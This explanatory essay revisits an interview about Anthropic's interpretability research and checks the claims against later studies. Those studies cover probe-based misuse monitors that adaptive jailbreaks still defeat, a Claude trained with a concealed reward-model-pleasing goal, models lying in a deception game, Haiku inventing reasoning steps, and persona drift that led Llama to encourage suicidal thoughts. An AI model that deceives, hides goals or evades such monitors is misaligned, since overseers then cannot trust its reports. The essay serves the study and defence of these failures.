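Roose's favourite feature was 1M/885402, which represents "immaterial or non-physical spiritual beings like ghosts, souls, or angels". He said it activates when you ask Claude what is going on in its head. He recalled thinking, "Oh, my god, Claude is possessed," and asked Batson whether he was reading it right. Batson suggested that maybe Claude "knows that it is some kind of an immaterial being".

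The ghost feature came from a small experiment in which the researchers asked Sonnet four questions: "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?" They looked for the features that were most active across all four, and discarded any that also responded to a question about the weather. The ghost feature is therefore associated with the whole set of questions, not only Roose's. Several of the twelve features on the list are much duller, including those for people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it, employees doing a service job, and quotation marks.

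*Scaling Monosemanticity* urges caution about the whole list, noting that a model might use its features for emotions to say that it has none. By the same logic, a model about to explain that it has no body could well need a concept of things without bodies, which would make the ghost feature fairly ordinary. Roose was mostly joking, but his question was direct, and Batson answered it with friendly speculation instead of the paper's warning.

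### Stimulating the nerve

When the conversation reached the Golden Gate Bridge, Roose asked how this differed from ChatGPT's custom instructions. Users could already tell ChatGPT to act like the bridge and get a similar answer.

Batson compared clamping to a small electric shock that makes a muscle twitch, which he said is "different than telling you to move your arm". If you think a certain nerve controls the arm, you can stimulate it and see whether the arm moves. The team likewise turned up the feature to check that it was more than "just something correlated" with the bridge. This is his best analogy because it separates clamping from prompting and explains why an experiment that looked like a prank was a serious test.

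He went further and said that the feature "is where the Golden Gate Bridge sits". The test can't establish that, because other features may produce the same effect.

### Spaghetti and Rwanda

Batson said Anthropic had released Golden Gate Claude to make the research "really tangible". When asked for its favourite food, the model recommended eating on the bridge and named cioppino, a San Francisco fish stew. It tried to open a file called goldengatebridge.txt when asked for a program that loads a file. Newton took the cioppino as a sign of how concepts cluster inside the model. He may be right, but the answer isn't strong evidence, because almost any text about the bridge is also likely to mention San Francisco.

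Roose read out a recipe for spaghetti and meatballs that someone had posted. It started normally, with a pound of ground beef, three cups of breadcrumbs and a teaspoon of salt. Then it called for two cups of warm water "for good visibility", the Golden Gate Bridge "for incredible views", and a mile of Pacific beach for a walk after the meal. As with Willison's pretzels, the model kept the form of a recipe and most of its contents but added references to the bridge.

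In the second, stranger screenshot, a user had asked about the Rwandan genocide. The model offered some factual bullet points, then wrote that the genocide had happened in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1937, the year the bridge opened, and labelled its own statement false. Roose said the model seemed to know that it was obsessed with the bridge but not to understand why, and admitted that he was anthropomorphising. Newton asked what was happening inside the model.

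Batson explained that a language model produces a token, adds it to the text, and reads the whole text again before producing the next one. Once Claude had finished the sentence about San Francisco, that sentence was part of its input, next to a question about Rwanda. The bridge feature was still turned up, but the rest of the model was working normally and detected that something was wrong. The behavior also depended on the strength of the clamp, which Anthropic had set high enough for the bridge to keep coming up but low enough that the model didn't just repeat "bridge, bridge, bridge". Batson called the result a mélange of ordinary Claude and "extra bridgeness".

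Batson gave no measurements to support this account of the Rwanda answer, but it fits another experiment in the paper. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The researchers found this unnerving and wrote that it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". There too, one part of the model seems to have produced the text while other parts reacted against it.

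The explanation also doesn't require what Roose described. To label the sentence false, the model only had to read it and compare it with what it had learned about Rwanda, as it might with a false sentence a user had typed. It didn't need to know that it was obsessed or that anyone had changed its internal state.

Later in the interview, Roose raised Olah's warning about the missing features with Batson, who explained that a model squeezes its concepts together because that is efficient. The dictionary deliberately undoes this by giving every rare concept its own pattern, so it is bound to be "exceedingly inefficient". Batson agreed that finding all the features with the current method would be prohibitively expensive. Roose suggested billions of dollars, and Batson replied, "something completely insane". The paper itself gives no cost estimate. Batson expected better methods to bring the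 cost down, and he thought researchers might need to unpack only the parts of the model that worried them.

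## What the hosts said it meant, and how those claims have held up

The interview encouraged both Newton and Roose, for different reasons. Newton had long asked how anyone could make AI systems safe without knowing how they work. AI companies kept answering that they had teams working on the problem, but those teams had mostly published results on toy models. Newton thought Anthropic had made a leap by finally studying a model of the size that people use.

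According to The New York Times' transcript, Roose told Batson that Microsoft's inability to explain his conversation with its chatbot Sydney had fuelled his anxiety more than the chatbot's behaviour had, and that the new research loosened a knot in his chest a little. After the interview he said he felt "slightly more hopeful", though his P(doom), an estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, was roughly unchanged. That was a sensible reaction, because finding concepts inside a model doesn't make anyone safer until someone can use them.

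Earlier in the episode, Newton had said that language models "truly do not know anything" and only reshuffle words from the internet, a view that fits poorly with a map of a model's concepts. He saw proof of this in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, which had told people to eat a small rock every day and to put glue on pizza. Roose mostly blamed Google's model, because rival AI search products didn't all make such stupid errors. Neither host returned to the disagreement when Batson described the concepts inside Claude.

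Later evidence counts against Newton's version. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Dallas being in Texas, and then for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. It's hard to see how a model that only shuffled words would have a Texas step to replace. But a model can contain a lot of knowledge and still repeat a joke from The Onion as fact, because judging a source is a different skill.

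### Catching bad behaviour as it happens

Roose asked how the research would make models safer. Batson said monitoring was one of the easiest applications. If researchers know which feature goes with scam emails, they can monitor that feature, which will be on whenever the model writes a scam email, no matter how the user jailbroke the model (tricked it into ignoring its safety training). The company can then cut the answer off. Roose liked the idea of catching the problem earlier than existing checks, which graded the output after the model had written it.

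In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a similar attempt to use features to detect harmful requests inside Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They compared the features with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that needs no dictionary. To make a probe, researchers train a single set of weights on labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts. The probe multiplies each number in the model's internal state by its weight and adds up the results to get a score.

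The team trained its detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, including jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

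No single feature could separate even the training prompts properly. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. The team had expected a few clean concepts to carry over to unfamiliar jailbreaks better than a probe that could use the model's whole internal state. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when they read the autoencoder's reconstructions of those states instead of the originals, so the autoencoder was losing information the task needed.

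The features did help the team find a flaw in its data. One feature that seemed to respond to question marks was suspiciously good at telling the two sets of prompts apart, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. Even this use may not require a dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that simple methods had similar success at finding such flaws, and that adding features to ordinary probes did not consistently improve them. Smith and colleagues mention one better result, from Anthropic, where features were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. They still decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, and guessed that the field had put too much effort into them.

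Batson's broader idea, that a company can spot misuse by reading a model's internal state, has done much better than the features. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to put probes into the public version of Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. The model computes its internal states anyway, so a probe needs almost no extra computation. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best probe did about as well as a language model that judged every prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost. When the team sent the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe results to a language model, the error rate fell below that of either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

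Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over thousands of tokens dilutes the signal from a brief harmful passage. One of the team's fixes was to use the highest score anywhere in the text instead of the average.

Batson's promise that monitoring would work however someone jailbroke the model has not come true. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts to the defence. Their probes also examine the user's prompt, whereas Batson imagined catching the model while it was answering.

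### The features nobody has found

A monitor built on features can only watch the ones researchers have found, and Batson had conceded that finding them all would cost far too much. A year later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and put the number found in Claude 3 Sonnet at over 30 million. That figure appears to include the dead features. The 12 million live ones would be about 1% of a billion.

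More computing power may not be enough to find the rest. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features the researchers had chosen themselves. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Finding features in real models may be easier or harder, and nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check the results against.

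Probes let researchers follow Batson's suggestion to unpack only the worrying parts of a model without using much compute, but somebody has to think of the danger first and collect examples of it. The best remaining argument for building a dictionary is that it might reveal a problem nobody was looking for.

Anthropic has some evidence for this. Its researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of satisfying the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features for it inside the model. Amodei describes a similar exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Anthropic had created the problem in both cases, so there was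 certainly one to find.

### Lying or guessing

Batson said that the reason for an answer sometimes matters more than the answer. A model's false answer could be a lie or a guess, and only a lie would worry him. Roose imagined looking inside the model and seeing that the "I'm lying my face off" feature was active, and Batson agreed.

Researchers have made real progress in explaining why models guess, and can now trace at least one kind of made-up answer to a cause. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's default response to a question is to say that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and things suppress that default and the model answers. It declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer"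 features, Haiku claimed fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. The model can also make up an answer without this intervention, when it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person.

They also asked the model for the cosine of a large number. Its answer described a calculation, but they found no sign that the model had done one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to it. Their failure to find a calculation is weaker evidence than the Batkin experiment, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes and could have missed the calculation. Following the features also took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, so nobody could have used this method to check a chatbot's answers as it wrote them.

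The simple version of Roose's lying feature has held up poorly. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models the role of a secret leader in a party game. The other players demanded to know which side the model was on, and lying was the easiest way to win. Every model lied at least once. The researchers then examined Gemma 2 features whose automatic labels mentioned deception or falsehood. Most stayed inactive during the lies, and only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably.

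They also adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from Meta, but it kept lying about its side. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them. The study was preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models. As with the deception features in Sonnet, a feature labeled "deception and betrayal" may respond only to text about deceit.

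Probes have had trouble with lies too. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on one collection of honest and dishonest answers and tested them on four other kinds of lie. They used Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC of their basic probe, reading from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. The last column is for a probe that was trained and tested on the same kind of lie and read the model's state after a follow-up question about whether it had just been deceptive.

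| Kind of lie | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending to be something it isn't, such as human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picking a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.13 is much worse than chance, and means the probe usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. The last column shows that the model's internal state does distinguish lies from honest answers in all four cases, but what a probe learns from one kind of lie may be useless or backwards for another. Moustafa and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 27B, which didn't solve the problem because they did only about as well as the raw internal states.

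*Rift* (2026) reports a positive result. An internal measure called residual rank was higher for every lie a model invented than for a truthful answer about the same fact. Telling the model to make its lies sound natural didn't help it evade detection. But the test compared each lie with a truthful answer, which a monitor in a real product would not have. Other detectors carry over badly to new kinds of lie, so this one needs to be tested on them too before anyone relies on it.

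### How a chatbot changes persona

Roose wanted to know why Sydney had behaved as it did, and Batson thought the field was heading towards explaining how a model slips from one persona into another. This hope has held up best of those raised in the interview, although the researchers who made the most progress on it did not use a dictionary of features.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that a model's character traits correspond to directions in its internal state and that training can push a model along them. Building on this, Lu and colleagues asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average internal state in each. They then subtracted the average over all the fully played roles from the model's state when it was behaving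 normally. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual helpful character.

The team then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. Requests to reflect on their own workings, or to say what being an AI feels like, were among the messages that moved them furthest. Roose's question about Sydney's shadow self resembles these requests. When the researchers directly pushed the models far down the axis, two of the three began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

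These results also complicate Microsoft's explanation that long conversations made the chatbot erratic. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how much that position changed from the previous turn. This suggests that what the user has just said matters more than how far the model had already drifted. Length may still matter indirectly, because people tend to ask stranger things two hours into a conversation than at the start.

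The further a model had moved from the assistant end, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Drifting isn't always harmful, though. A model playing an angel gives fewer harmful answers than one playing a demon, even though both roles are about equally far from the model's usual character.

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit the drift, called activation capping. Let **h** be the model's internal state at some layer, **v** the Assistant Axis and τ the lowest position that the researchers allow. The new state is

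$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\min(\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The term in angle brackets is the model's current position on the axis. If that is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Suppose **v** has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 2. The minimum is then −3, so the formula adds three units of **v** and brings the position up to 5. This is gentler than clamping because it changes the position only when it is below τ.

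The team applied the cap at several neighbouring layers of Qwen and Llama, then tested the models on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to get harmful answers. The cap cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, uncapped Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and the cap mitigated this.

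This research offers a plausible explanation for the slip, which Microsoft could not give Roose in 2023. But Lu and colleagues did not study the model behind Sydney, so their findings don't establish what went wrong with it. They also don't explain why Sydney's messages turned to love rather than some other theme.

### Dials for users

Batson's favourite feature was one for extravagant praise. When the researchers turned it up, Claude told someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses" that the idea was genius. Normally it would explain that the phrase already existed. Newton recognised the problem, because he sometimes showed Claude drafts of his column and didn't trust its compliments. Roose asked whether users might eventually get a dial to turn sycophancy up on a bad day and down when they wanted honest criticism.

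Batson suggested that Newton just tell Claude to behave like a severe Russian mathematician who gives one compliment per lifetime. He said Anthropic would consider releasing dials if they proved the best way to help people get what they want. Roose also worried that such controls would help people turn off a model's safeguards. Batson replied that anyone with their own copy of a model could already remove those with about $2 of computing, and that Anthropic would put any dials through its usual safety checks.

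The advice to ask held up in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of making two small Gemma 2 models work a given concept into their answers, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. This is close to the test that Casper had called for. A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a fluent answer about the bridge that ignored the question would score zero.

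On average, prompting scored 0.894, LoRA (a lightweight form of fine-tuning) 0.615, the older method of steering with average internal states 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. Wu and colleagues gave the older method 144 examples for each concept, while Templeton and colleagues had used only a handful.

Casper had given odds of at least 80% to the three predictions the Sonnet paper fulfilled, and 25% or less to the other seven, such as fixing a harmful behaviour by hand. On the forecasting site Manifold, users bet on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten within a year on a model about as good as Sonnet. That market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, resolved to "no" on 2 June 2025.

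The steering result was partly due to picking the wrong features. Wu and colleagues relied on automatic labels, which they admit often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several forums, their features steered about as well as the LoRA baseline from *AxBench*. Prompting still worked best, and it also did better with these labels than with the automatic ones, so some of the gain may come from easier concepts, though Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this can't account for all of it.

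Neither study tested a dial for sycophancy, and a trait may be harder to control than a topic. Researchers do have something like Roose's dials. DeLeeuw and colleagues used a dashboard from the company Goodfire to change Llama's deception features. But Jørgensen and Hansen doubt that this kind of control belongs in a finished product. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful for checking that a feature does what its label describes.
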